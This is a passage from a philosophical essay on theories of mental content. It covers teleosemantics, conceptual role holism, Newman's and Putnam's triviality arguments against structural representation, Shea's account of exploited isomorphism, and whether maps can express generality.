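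Ruth Millikan set out the best-known version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She looks at the consumer of a representation, the mechanism that uses it. In one of her later examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers, the consumers, take cover. Taking cover helped their ancestors only when there was danger, and otherwise just interrupted their feeding. On Millikan's theory, the slap means that there is danger because danger must be present for the consumers' response to do its job in the way that explains why the response survived. The slap need not be a very reliable sign of danger. Beavers could slap the water at every falling branch, and the practice might still survive if taking cover for no reason did them little harm.

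Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at the mechanism that produces the representation. Her theory is an informational version of teleosemantics, on which a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. She applies it to toads, which hunt a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise across their field of view, like a worm, but mostly ignore the same strip when it moves sideways. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain respond in a similar pattern. On Neander's theory, these cells represent something small and elongated moving lengthwise, since that is what the toad's visual system has the function of detecting, whereas on Millikan's theory they represent food, since snapping benefits the toad only when it catches food.

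Neander's answer fits better with how neuroscientists explain the toad's vision, because the cells respond to shape and movement whether or not the object is nutritious. Millikan's fits better with explanations of why the snapping is useful. It isn't obvious that both kinds of explanation need to give the representation the same content.

Neither theory extends easily to the concept of metal. Natural selection did not equip people to think about metals in particular, and people use thoughts about metals in so many ways that it is hard to identify one response that determines the content of those thoughts. Millikan answers that a new representation can derive a function from an older mechanism, such as a capacity for learning, whose function is to produce representations suited to new circumstances. This extension is reasonable, but it leaves a lot for an account of learning to explain.

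### Can two thinkers share a concept?

Fodor and Lepore's main complaint about conceptual role semantics is that it makes content holistic, meaning that the meaning of each representation depends on the meanings of all the others. The argument assumes that some of a word's inferential connections belong to its meaning. If there is no principled way to separate these from the rest, then all of the word's connections belong to its meaning. Each connection leads to another word with connections of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such a chain from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia". So if two people differ in even one inference, the difference spreads, and they share no meanings.

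This would be a serious problem. When the child says that all metals are solid and the chemist says that they aren't, they would not be contradicting each other, because they would mean different things by "metal". The child also could not change her mind, because once she gave up the inference from "metal" to "solid", she would be rejecting a different thought from the one she used to accept. She could not even reach a new conclusion by valid reasoning, since accepting it would change the meanings of the words in her premises.

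Fodor and Lepore also argue that inferential roles are not compositional. Someone might infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. Measuring inferential role by probabilities does not help, because the probabilities for the parts don't determine the probability for the whole. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, and ten of the cows are brown. In one case, nine of the brown cows are dangerous, and no other cow or brown thing is. In another, the brown cows are harmless, but nine other cows and nine other brown things are dangerous. In both cases, the chance of being dangerous is 0.9 per cent for a cow and 0.09 per cent for a brown thing. But for a brown cow it is 90 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

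Many role theorists reply that only some inferences determine meaning. Block calls this view molecularism in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. In his example, "chase" might mean "try to catch", and people with very different beliefs about chasing could share that meaning. Most would say that the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is part of the phrase's meaning and the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is not. This looks like the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on the facts. W. V. Quine argued in the 1950s that no such principled distinction exists, and Fodor and Lepore rely on that conclusion.

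Block gives an ingenious answer in his 1998 article. If the inferences that help determine meaning must be analytic, then a holist, who counts all inferences, needs analyticity as much as anyone. If they need not be analytic, a molecularist doesn't need analyticity either. So rejecting analyticity doesn't by itself make holism true. But the molecularist still has to say which inferences determine meaning. Paul Horwich proposes choosing the basic regularity that explains the rest of a word's use. For "and", the three rules are a good candidate. For "metal", it might be a tendency to apply the word to whatever is the same kind of stuff as familiar samples of iron, copper and gold. The child and the chemist could share that tendency, but it isn't purely inferential, because it depends on samples in the world.

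Another reply is that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. In 1986 Block suggested replacing "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. If the child and the chemist share nine out of ten inferences from "metal", that seems like enough for them to disagree about the tenth. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore answer that nobody can count shared inferences without first deciding which ones are the same. The inference from "metal" to "heavy" is the same for the child and the chemist only if they mean the same by "heavy", and a holist can't assume that.

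The answer works against counting inferences one by one, but it may not work against comparing the two networks as wholes. Someone could look for a pairing of the child's representations with the chemist's that preserves as many inferential connections as possible, without knowing in advance what any of the representations means. This would be a partial structure-preserving map from one mind to another, though there might be more than one good pairing.

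Holism also need not make meaning as unstable as Fodor and Lepore suppose. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, points out that every use of a word might help to determine its meaning without every change in use changing that meaning, much as every vote helps to decide an election although one more vote rarely changes the winner. Total instability follows only if different patterns of use always determine different meanings. This reply seems to me the most promising of the three, though its defender still needs to explain how use determines meaning.

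### Two factors, and what keeps them together

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example (1975) raised another problem for role theories. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have made the same inferences with "water", yet according to Putnam they referred to different liquids. So the role a word plays inside a person's head does not determine what it refers to.

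In both of his articles, Block responds with a two-factor theory. One factor is a representation's conceptual role inside the head, and the other is its reference or truth condition, which perhaps depends on causal relations to the surroundings. "Water" has the same role on both planets but refers to different things, while "table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same thing but have different roles. The theory also handles "I am ill" well, because two people who say it follow the same rule, that "I" refers to the speaker, but their statements have different truth conditions.

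But nothing in the theory seems to keep inferential role and truth conditions aligned. Fodor and Lepore ask why there couldn't be a sentence with the inferential role of "Water is greenish" that is true if and only if three is prime. Someone who accepted it would expect rivers to look green, even though the truth of the belief had nothing to do with rivers. Block replies that anyone who accepts that there are inferential roles and truth conditions can ask which ones go together, whether or not these are two factors of meaning.

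That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the two factors so often fit together. Toribio (1997) argues in *Twin Pleas* that a theory of content for psychology has to explain this. A thirsty person who believes that there is water in a glass usually drinks and is satisfied. The conceptual roles of her mental states explain why she reaches for the glass, and the truth of her belief explains why reaching for it works. If the two factors were completely independent, their frequent fit would be a coincidence.

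Block suggested in 1986 that conceptual role determines which sort of reference a representation has, for instance whether a word refers like a name or like "I". Toribio objects that this identifies which theory of reference to apply but doesn't explain how a conceptual role in a particular thinker connects with a particular thing.

The objection has less force for some words than for others. If the three rules for "and" preserve truth, a symbol with that role can't have the truth condition of "or". The roles of "water" and "metal" leave their reference open, so something else has to connect role and reference. Gilbert Harman replaces the two factors with a single "long-armed" role that extends beyond the skin to the things a person sees and handles, so that drinking water is part of the role of "water". Teleosemanticists could instead explain the connection historically, since learning and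 selection tend to keep uses of a representation that succeed with the things it refers to. Either way, the theorist can no longer treat the factors as completely independent.

### The structure in semantic theories

None of these theories requires a representation to resemble what it represents, but most assume a lot of structure. The truth-conditional derivation depends on a match between the parts of a sentence and the parts of the proposition it expresses. Fodor and Lepore themselves call this match an isomorphism.

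Role theories also need structure. Block's 1986 argument depends on thoughts being structured, and a symbol counts as "and" because of its place in a pattern of inferences, a place that many different symbols could occupy. Informational theories seem to need the least structure, since a beep can carry information without having parts that stand for parts of anything. But a thermometer does better than a beep because the heights of its column come in the same order as the temperatures they indicate, and Millikan explicitly requires representations to map onto what they represent by an isomorphism.

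Using words well also tends to produce a structural match, such as the one between the chain of names in the three metro sentences and the metro line. A semantic theorist can treat this match as a result of using the names successfully, whereas a structural theorist would say it is one reason the names mean what they do.

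## Can structure alone settle what is represented?

If the chain of names is one reason why the names mean what they do, it should have been possible for the chain not to match the metro line. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that such matches are very hard to avoid. He was responding to *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which Bertrand Russell held that people can know the structure of the unperceived world but not its intrinsic qualities. For example, someone who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the causes of the notes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is.

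Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, was attracted to Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, because it explains how we could know anything about events that nobody perceives. But he thought it left almost nothing to know. On this view, we can say only that the world has a certain structure under some relation, and that is true of any collection with the right number of members. So we could learn only how many things the unperceived world contains.

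### The proof, and a count

The proof is short. Let *V* be a set of vehicles with a relation *R*, and let *T* be any set with as many members as *V*. Pair off the members of the two sets however you like, and call the pairing *f*. Now let *R\** be the relation that holds between *f(x)* and *f(y)* whenever *x R y*, and in no other case. Then for all *x* and *y* in *V*:

*x R y* if and only if *f(x) R\* f(y)*.

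The left side implies the right by the definition of *R\**. The right side implies the left because *f* is one-to-one, so *f(x)* is the counterpart only of *x*, and *f(y)* only of *y*. If *T* has more members than *V*, the same construction works on part of *T*.

The proof assumes that a relation is just a set of pairs, as it is in set theory and on Russell's definition. *R\** then exists automatically. *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension*, a paper on Newman's argument, gives the example of a representation with three objects and a relation that holds between only one pair of them. Any three things in the world will match it, since one can choose two of them and take the relation that holds only between those two.

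The metro strip has four marks, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them to the four stations. If *R\** has to be adjacency on the actual line, only two of these assignments preserve the strip's structure, the usual one and its reverse. If *R\** can be any relation among the stations, all 24 preserve it. An assignment and its reverse pick out the same relation, so the 24 assignments pick out 12 different relations.

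| Marks a, b, c, d go to | *R\** holds between | What *R\** is |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A and B, B and C, C and D | being neighbours |
| D, C, B, A | A and B, B and C, C and D | being neighbours |
| B, D, A, C | B and D, D and A, A and C | being different stations that are not neighbours |
| A, D, B, C | A and D, D and B, B and C | nothing simpler than this list |

The third row is the strip that gets every adjacency wrong. It is also a perfect map of which stations are not neighbours.

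Russell's claim was about knowledge, but a strongly structuralist theory of content faces the same difficulty. If structural match alone determines what a vehicle represents, the strip represents all 12 relations among the stations, and also the seasons of the year and any other four things. In *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, Collins (2009) calls this the non-uniqueness problem.

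Agreeing in advance which mark stands for which station doesn't help, because any relation among the stations is still matched by some relation among the marks. For example, the relation of having sold more tickets last year is matched by the relation that holds between two marks when the first mark's station outsold the second's. Shea makes the same point about a dominance hierarchy among macaques. He also observes that, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India drew any maps. The surveyors still had to do their work to produce a map, so a match alone is not enough.

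Newman concluded that Russell had to allow that people know at least one relation directly, and suggested causal proximity between events. Learning the world's structure with respect to that relation would be a substantial discovery. Isaac (2019) says in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that Russell acknowledged the force of the criticism in a letter to Newman and offered "co-punctuality" as a relation that people can perceive among their own perceptions. There is some doubt about what Russell meant to concede, because Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the text of the letter.

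### Truth conditions have a similar problem

Theories that start from truth don't escape this. Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that one can change what every name in a language refers to without changing the truth value of any sentence. The metro language is enough to show how. Replace its clauses for names and for "is next to" with these:

1. "A" refers to station B, "B" to station D, "C" to station A and "D" to station C.
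2. "is next to" is true of *x* and *y* if and only if *x* and *y* are different stations that are not neighbours.

"A is next to B" is now true if and only if B and D are different stations that are not neighbours. They meet this condition, so the sentence is still true. "A is next to C" is now true if and only if B and A are different stations that are not neighbours. They are neighbours, so the sentence is still false. All sixteen sentences keep their truth values, although every name now refers to a different station.

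The general method uses any permutation *p*, which sends each thing to some thing and no two things to the same one. A name that referred to *s* now refers to *p(s)*, and a predicate that was true of *s* is now true of *p(s)*. The two changes cancel out in a sentence that combines a name and a predicate, so the sentence keeps its truth value. This is Newman's construction again, with *p* in place of *f*.

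The new clauses depend on the line's actual layout. If the operator opened a track from D back to A, "A is next to D" would become true on the ordinary reading. On the new reading it would stay false, because it concerns B and C, which would still be neighbours. Putnam's full argument avoids this by letting the predicate's reference vary with the facts. In any possible circumstance, "is next to" is true of B and D just when A and B are neighbours in that circumstance, and likewise for the other pairs. Every sentence then has the same truth value in every possible circumstance as on the ordinary reading. So even a complete list of truth conditions for sentences would not determine what the words refer to.

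Putnam had reached a related result the year before using the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in logic. If a theory in a standard first-order language is true of some infinite collection, it is also true of infinite collections of other sizes. Isaac points out that the truth of such a theory does not even settle how many things it is about, which was the one thing Russell could still learn from structure alone if Newman was right.

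Putnam's permutations are less damaging than Newman's argument in one respect, because they preserve the truth conditions of whole sentences, whereas Newman's argument preserves only how many things there are. Davidson could therefore accept that reference is indeterminate and consider this harmless. He thought reference was only a step in working out the truth conditions of sentences, so two schemes of reference that gave the same truth conditions would be equally good. But this doesn't explain how sentences get their truth conditions, and most theorists also want there to be a fact about whether a thought refers to station A or to something else.

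### A causal anchor

Stampe thought causation could supply the correlation that Wittgenstein's picture theory presupposed. In Stampe's example, causation makes a photograph one of Judy and not of her twin. Causation also runs in only one direction, which answers Goodman's objection that resemblance is symmetric but representation is not.

Stampe required features of the object to cause the corresponding features of the representation; a causal link between the two was not enough. For example, a pen in a metro driver's cab might mark a roll of paper each time the doors open. After one trip through stations A, B, C and D, the paper would have four marks in a row. Each mark is caused in part by a stop at a particular station, which rules out all but one of the 24 ways to match the marks to the stations. The order of the marks also depends on the order of the stations. If C had come before B,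 the marks for B and C would have changed places.

Without this second dependence, causation would link only single marks to single stations. Some relation among the marks would still match ticket sales, and nothing would exclude it. In fact, that relation is excluded because ticket sales had no influence on where the pen made the marks.

Rudolf Carnap came across Newman's problem independently in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), where he tried to describe all scientific knowledge in purely structural terms, without pointing at anything. He asked whether one could identify every point on the Eurasian rail network this way. If the connections didn't distinguish two points, one could add the number of inhabitants, then historical relations. He concluded that if no relation known to science distinguished them, they did not differ for science at all. The metro line has the same problem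 on a small scale. Adjacency alone can't distinguish A from D, or B from C, because reversing the line preserves every adjacency, so the count above gives two assignments for adjacency. A passenger can remove the ambiguity by standing on the platform at A and pointing to mark a.

*Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* argues that pointing, understood broadly, answers Newman too. Newman's argument assumes that a structural claim says only that there is *some* relation with a certain structure. But if scientists have already referred to a particular relation, their claim that it has this structure could easily be false. They can refer to the relation without first having a description of it, just as someone with amnesia can know that he is in pain while knowing nothing else about who he is. The pointing need not be a single act, either. A person who uses a map can point to a spot and say "I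 am here", but the way they use the map, rather than any one gesture, establishes which way round it goes.

This seems right about scientists, but it arguably concedes most of Newman's point, since something other than structure still has to select the relation. A theory of mental content also can't take pointing for granted, because a person who points already has thoughts about what she is pointing at. The causal part of the proposal therefore has to select the relation.

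Putnam also raised a more general objection. Suppose a theorist adds that "A" refers to whatever causes people to use "A" in the right way. Putnam replied that this is just one more sentence, and a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" along with everything else. In 1984, David Lewis answered that the theorist requires causation itself to connect words with things, whether or not anyone has stated this, rather than requiring a sentence about causation to come out true. Lewis's answer is convincing, and it works for any constraint on reference, not only a causal one. If Putnam's objection succeeded, no theory of reference could be correct, because a theorist has to state any theory in words.

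If a causal anchor determines what a representation is about, structure can still determine how the representation depicts it. Collins defends this view. He argues that reference resembles causation, because both are relations to a particular thing and run in only one direction, and that predication resembles isomorphism, because one predicate can apply to many things and one structure can match many others. He therefore explains reference by causal history and predication by the preservation of structure.

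### Do some relations count for more?

Lewis accepted that Putnam's reasoning was formally correct but denied that all relations are equally good candidates for what our words refer to. He appealed mainly to naturalness rather than causation. On his view, some relations are better candidates because they are more natural, in that they mark real similarities and differences in the world. Isaac traces this answer to an earlier paper by G. H. Merrill, who showed that building such privileged relations into the theory of models blocks Putnam's proof. Carnap had similarly said that his structural descriptions were about "founded" relations, meaning those that people can experience.

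On this proposal, the strip represents adjacency because being neighbours is a more natural relation than the list in the last row of the table. It is also more natural than not being neighbours, at least on Lewis's view that a relation is less natural the longer its definition from the most basic ones. A strong structuralist should like this repair best, because it doesn't depend on causes or users, and the match still determines the content once facts about the world have narrowed the candidates.

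Newman had already rejected an answer of this kind, which distinguishes "real" relations from "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. His example had four objects, named with the Latin letter a and the Greek letters α, β and γ. The relation that links a to each of the others, and no other pair, looks fictitious when defined by listing its pairs. But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. The defender therefore has to require relations to be important as well as real. Newman thought that there was no criterion of importance for relations nobody perceives, and that it would be absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world.

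Lewis was willing to accept something close to what Newman found absurd, and philosophers such as Theodore Sider have since developed the idea that reality has a privileged structure. Newman made a further point that applies even if this metaphysics is defensible, as it may well be. To show that a structural claim is informative, we would need evidence that some structures do not belong to any privileged relation. If the metro's stations had opened in the order A, C, B, D, the strip would match both the line and the sequence of openings (for the openings, b would be assigned to C and c to B). Opening one after another is not obviously a less natural relation than being adjacent on the track.

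Naturalness also cannot decide between the two assignments for adjacency. It can favour one of the 12 relations, but both the usual assignment and its reverse preserve that relation. And people often represent unnatural relations. An electoral map may show districts whose boundaries politicians drew to win elections, and readers readily take it to represent those districts rather than some more natural division of the territory. Lewis can allow for this, because he thought reference depends on a balance between naturalness and how people use their words. But then the map represents the districts because of how people use it.

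### Is the objection a confusion?

Isaac thinks the triviality objection confuses two levels of the claim that a representation is isomorphic to its target. At the conceptual level, the claim is that the vehicle and the target each have some distinguished parts and relations, and that those of one mirror those of the other. At the mathematical level, one builds a model of each and proves that the two models are isomorphic. Newman and Putnam prove results about mathematical models and then apply them to the conceptual claim.

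An example from mathematics shows what he has in mind. There are as many whole numbers as fractions, so one can pair them off. But there is always another fraction between any two fractions, and there is no whole number between 2 and 3, so no pairing preserves their usual order. Someone could define a new order on the fractions that makes them match. This would convince nobody that the fractions are ordered like the whole numbers, because the question was about the order they already had.

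Isaac also describes David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex in the late 1950s. They knew that the wiring from the eye maps the visual scene onto cells in the cortex, and they could record from single cells, but they didn't know which features of the scene the cells responded to. Spots of light and random images didn't make the cells fire. Then they pushed a slide too far into the projector, its edge moved across the screen, and a cell fired. If an isomorphism were as easy to get as Newman's proof suggests, they could have stipulated a feature that matched the cell's firing. Instead, they had to find one among the features that could affect the cell through the cat's eyes.

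This shows that the objection does not undermine ordinary scientific claims of isomorphism, where everyone involved already knows which relations are in question or how to look for them. Isaac uses this point in particular against Putnam's later argument that every physical system implements every finite automaton, a triviality result that also matters for claims about neural networks. It is less clear that Isaac has answered the objection as a problem about content. He agrees with Newman that a claim of isomorphism means nothing until something distinguishes the relevant relations, and he requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. Unlike Lewis, he thinks that our practices of inquiry, rather than the world, distinguish these relations.

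That account is reasonable for a map or a scientific theory, but no inquirer has selected the relevant relations for a rat's brain. Isaac says that physiology, ecology and evolution impose the constraints on mental representations. If so, the rat's place cells represent nearness because of facts about how its brain works and what it needs, and a theory of content has to spell out those facts. Isaac's argument therefore defends theories that already include a condition beyond structure, but it doesn't show that a theory could do without one.

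### A match that the system uses

Shea's requirement, in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, that the system use the match does spell out such facts, because a system can use only some matches. In his more detailed account, a match between a relation *R* among vehicles and a relation *R\** among things is *exploitable* by a system if it meets two conditions:

1. Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to *R*.
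2. *R\**, and the things it relates, are of significance to the system, given the tasks it performs.

An *exploited correspondence* is a structural match that the system's processing is sensitive to and that directly helps to explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. These tasks are outcomes, such as getting to food, that the system can bring about from a range of starting points and that learning, survival or natural selection has reinforced.

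Shea illustrates the first condition with the colour of place cells. Suppose that their cell bodies differed slightly in hue, and that cells of similar hue had place fields near each other. Similarity in hue would then match nearness in space, but the rat could not use this match, because nothing else in its brain responds to a cell's hue. Processing does respond to which cells activate which. This sensitivity also has to be systematic, so that co-activation between cells 1 and 2 has the same sort of effect as co-activation between cells 3 and 4.

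The second condition limits the relations among the things represented. Co-activation among place cells matches countless relations among places, but nearness is the one that matters for finding a short route to food. Shea notes that this condition will usually exclude gerrymandered relations, as naturalness does, but without requiring a general theory of what is natural. He deliberately requires *R* to make a difference to processing but *R\** to make a difference to the task.

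Use and naturalness can give different answers about which relation a structure represents. Suppose a cleaning crew visits one station a night and must never clean neighbouring stations on consecutive nights. The crew works along a strip with marks in the order B, D, A, C. The strip is a poor map of the line, but the crew's success depends on adjacent marks corresponding to stations that are not neighbours. Shea's account therefore implies that the strip represents the relation of not being neighbours. That seems correct, even though being neighbours is the more natural relation.

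Many real matches fail the test. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes, so a relation among the calls matches "higher than". But no monkey compares one call with another to decide what to do, and the match doesn't help explain how the calls keep monkeys alive. In other cases, learning creates a match that a system can use. To a child who can't count, "one", "two" and "three" are just sounds. Once she has memorised the sequence, each word brings the next to mind, and she can use this relation between words to work with the relation between numbers.

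Shea explains content by exploitable matches, and he avoids circularity by defining exploitability through sensitivity and significance, without mentioning exploitation. But his account doesn't always settle what is represented. In an open arena, for example, either nearness or ease of travel would explain the rat's success. Shea accepts similar indeterminacy about whether a monkey's neurons represent that most of the dots on a screen are red or that the moving surface is mostly red. It is not obvious that a creature's representations should distinguish between two contents if its behaviour has never depended on the difference.

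Artiga makes exploitation part of the definition of structuralism, so a structuralist in this sense has given up the idea that structure is enough.

### What is left for structure

If causes, nature or use have to select the relevant match, a sceptic may wonder whether the match itself contributes anything. Ruth Millikan holds that an isomorphism is the basic relation between representations and the world, with function in a supporting role. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea asks whether her isomorphisms explain anything substantive. The vervets' calls show why this is a good worry. Once each call has its own meaning, there is automatically a mapping from calls to dangers, and Newman's construction guarantees that the mapping preserves any relation we like.

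Place cells are different, although structure doesn't fully determine what they represent either. On Shea's account, each cell represents a particular place because its activity correlates with the rat being there, and co-activation between two cells represents that their places are near each other. The correlations alone would let the rat recognise where it is, but working out a route while sitting still depends on the co-activation between cells.

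Structure can sometimes determine what a single vehicle stands for. An unlabelled dot on a map can still represent a particular town because of its position relative to London and the other dots. Shea imagines adding a cell to the rat's network that never responds to the rat's location. The cell would still represent a place if it had the right co-activation relations with the other cells.

If use has already settled that adjacent marks on the metro strip stand for adjacent stations, only two assignments remain. Tying mark a to station A excludes one of them and so determines what the other three marks stand for. On a line of forty stations, one such tie would determine what the other thirty-nine marks stand for. A loop of forty would need two ties, at stations not directly opposite each other, because rotating a loop, like reversing it, preserves every adjacency. The ties and the choice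 of relation have to come from outside the structure, but the remaining marks get their reference from their positions in it.

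## How can a representation be general?

The position of a mark on the metro strip can determine which station it refers to, but the mark still refers to one particular station. People also think about stations without having a particular one in mind, in at least three ways.

A concept such as "station" or "triangle" applies to many things, most of which the thinker will never encounter. Quantified thoughts about stations, such as "every station has a lift" and "some station is closed", concern how many stations have a property, and someone can know they are true without knowing which stations make them true. Concepts also recombine, as Evans's generality constraint requires. In the full version, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), a person who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every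 thing *b* she can think about. Evans made an exception for thoughts whose predicate is of the wrong category for the subject, such as the thought that a number is asleep.

A representational system can have one of these abilities without the others. A frog's motion detector responds to many different moving things but doesn't combine with a predicate. A language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred sentences of the form "*a* is *F*" and satisfies Evans's constraint. But it can't express "some station is closed" unless it has a word like "some".

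### Berkeley's triangle

If an idea represents triangles by having the structure of a triangle, it seems to need the structure of some particular triangle. George Berkeley raised this problem in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) against John Locke, who had written that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". Berkeley invited his readers to look for such an idea in their own minds, confident that they would fail to find one.

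Berkeley thought that a particular idea becomes general when a thinker uses it to stand for every other idea of the same sort. Suppose a geometer draws a triangle with angles of 50, 60 and 70 degrees. She draws a line through the top corner parallel to the base, and shows that copies of all three angles fit side by side along that line, so they add up to 180 degrees. Her proof doesn't depend on the sizes of the individual angles, so it holds for every triangle. She might also notice that the perpendicular from each corner to the opposite side falls inside her triangle, but in a triangle with an angle over 90 degrees, two of the perpendiculars fall outside. Whether she can correctly generalise from the drawing therefore depends on which of its features she relies on.

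This is a use theory of generality, and it suits a semantic account better than a structural one. But structural theorists can answer part of Berkeley's objection, because a structure-preserving map leaves out everything except the relations it preserves. The metro strip shows no distances, so it fits any line with four stations in a row, however far apart they are. Three dots, each joined to the other two, can represent the corners and sides of a triangle without representing its angles.

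The difficulty returns when the generality concerns the structure by which a representation matches what it represents. Three dots can't stand for polygons in general, since a polygon can have any number of corners from three upwards. A strip also can't represent a metro line while leaving the number of stations open, because the strip has a particular number of marks.

### Regions instead of points

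Peter Gärdenfors gave structural theorists another answer in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He describes a space in which each dimension is a way things can differ and more similar things are closer together. A particular thing is a point in this space, and a concept is a region.

For example, if we ignore size and list a triangle's angles from largest to smallest, each shape of triangle is a single point, such as 70-60-50, in a space of possible shapes. The concept "triangle" is the whole space, and "obtuse triangle" is the region where the largest angle is over 90 degrees. A region can contain both right-angled and oblique points, although Berkeley was right that no single point is both.

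Gärdenfors also proposed that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. This would help to explain how people learn a concept from a few examples. If a learner remembers one typical example of each colour and classifies any new shade by the nearest example, the resulting regions are convex, at least if distances in the space are Euclidean. Not every useful concept is convex. Geometers use the concept "isosceles" easily, but halfway between the isosceles triangles with angles 80-80-20 and 100-40-40 is 90-60-30, which isn't isosceles. Gärdenfors can reply that "isosceles" is not a natural concept in his sense.

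It is less clear what the region is in a brain or a network. At any one time, a network's activity is a single point in activation space. A later stage may respond in the same way to every point in the region, and that common response may make the region a concept. If so, the concept's generality depends partly on what the system does with its states, as Berkeley thought.

Regions nevertheless help with predicates, and they can express some universal claims. For example, the region for obtuse triangles lies inside the region for triangles with two acute angles. But most universal claims cannot be expressed this way. "Every station has a lift" can be true of a line even though a station without a lift is possible, so the region for stations does not lie inside the region for places with lifts. The claim is about which points the actual stations occupy. "Some station" does not name a vague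 sort of station, so no point or region in the space of stations corresponds to it.

Gärdenfors's followers could use a different space, in which each point is a state of the whole line. If each of four stations is either open or closed, there are 16 points. "Every station is open" is true at one of them, and "some station is closed" is true at the other 15. Those 15 do not form a convex region if we measure distance by the number of stations that differ. The state in which only A is closed differs at two stations from the state in which only B is closed. The state in which every station is open lies halfway between them, but it is outside the region. A new line would also need a new space, even though "some" means the same on every line. The geometry therefore adds little to a list of the states in which the sentence is true.

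### What the strip can say about "not", "or", "some" and "every"

Suppose a mapmaker puts a cross above the mark for each closed station and leaves the other marks bare, so a bare mark means the station is open.

| Sentence | How to show it on the strip | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| B is not closed | Leave b bare | The strip also shows whether A, C and D are closed |
| A or C is closed | No arrangement of crosses does this | Stripes on a and c could mean "at least one of these" |
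| Some station is closed | No arrangement of crosses does this | Stripes on all four marks would do it, if the line has no other stations |
| Every station is closed | Put crosses on all four marks | The strip also shows how many stations there are, and in what order |

A mapmaker can put crosses on four marks in 16 ways, and each way describes one complete state of the line. If the mapmaker can also use a question mark to mean "not known", there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible strips, but none means just "some station is closed". That sentence allows 15 states, while a strip can allow only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, because each question mark doubles the number. But someone with the names of the four stations, "is closed", "not", "and" and "or" can write a sentence for any of the 65,536 sets of the 16 states.

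The strip represents "every" better than "some", but only if the mapmaker has the complete list of stations. A passenger who reads in the newspaper that every station now has a lift, but doesn't know how many stations there are, can believe this without being able to draw it.

She could write the sentence along the edge of the strip, but then it is the sentence that expresses the generality. Real maps often contain words, and Greenberg borrows John Kulvicki's phrase "picture-language hybrids" for such maps.

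### Is a map a kind of sentence?

Camp agrees that stripes or flashing lights could express "or" on a map, and even "if". But the effect comes from the meaning someone assigns to the stripes or lights, because the map still combines its marks in the same way. Putting a marker at a place always means that something is at that place. So a map can't represent just that someone in a red shirt has a gun, without also representing where that person is, even if only in relation to other things on the map.

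Camp contrasts this with four features of the operations that build propositions. They combine a few separate elements at a time, accept nearly any subject matter, treat the elements differently (so "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves Bob"), and can apply to their own results. The last feature matters for quantifiers. "Every passenger uses some station" may mean that each passenger uses one station or another, or that there is one station they all use, depending on which quantifier falls within the scope of the other. Camp finds nothing in the way maps combine marks that could produce this difference.

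Some maps do seem to be general, however. Camp imagines drawing a plan for an estate before finding a site, and a drugstore chain's head office sending every branch the same floor plan. Each plan can fit many places. The first is an instruction to build one such estate somewhere, and the second to arrange every store in the same way. The two drawings could have the same format, so the difference between "some" and "every" seems to come from how people use them.

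In *Mental Maps*, Blumson draws a much weaker contrast between maps and language. He points to contour lines, which follow a recursive rule that each line represents a height one fixed interval above or below its neighbour. If the innermost of a set of circles stands for 300 metres and the ground falls by 50 metres per line, the next circles stand for 250, 200 and so on. A reader who knows the height of one line and the rule for the next can interpret any number of lines, much as someone who understands "Annette" and "the father of" can understand "the father of the father of Annette". Blumson also rejects Camp's view that resemblance gives maps a special kind of composition. He accepts that resemblance may explain why people adopt a system of maps, but he separates this from the system's syntax and semantics, which could be the same if people used it by convention.

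That distinction is sound, and maps do have systematic rules of composition. But the contour rule lets maps represent an unlimited number of heights and nothing else. It explains how a map-reader can understand indefinitely many maps, but not how a map could express "some".

Blumson also disagrees with Rescorla about whether maps contain predicates. In Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi's semantics, a colour on a map works like a predicate. If grey stands for mountains, the grey parts are correct only if the regions they stand for are mountainous and the other regions on the map are not. Rescorla objects that ordinary predicates don't have the second condition.

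Blumson answers by dropping the second condition. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says "Portugal is too mountainous", the other will gather that Spain is not, though the speaker hasn't said so. In the same way, readers expect a cooperative mapmaker to colour all the mountains. Rescorla had anticipated this reply and imagined cutting everything that isn't grey out of the map. Without the second condition, the cut map would have the same truth conditions as the whole one, yet nobody would take the holes to be flat land. Blumson replies that the cut map no longer represents those regions, so readers have no reason to expect it to show any mountains there.

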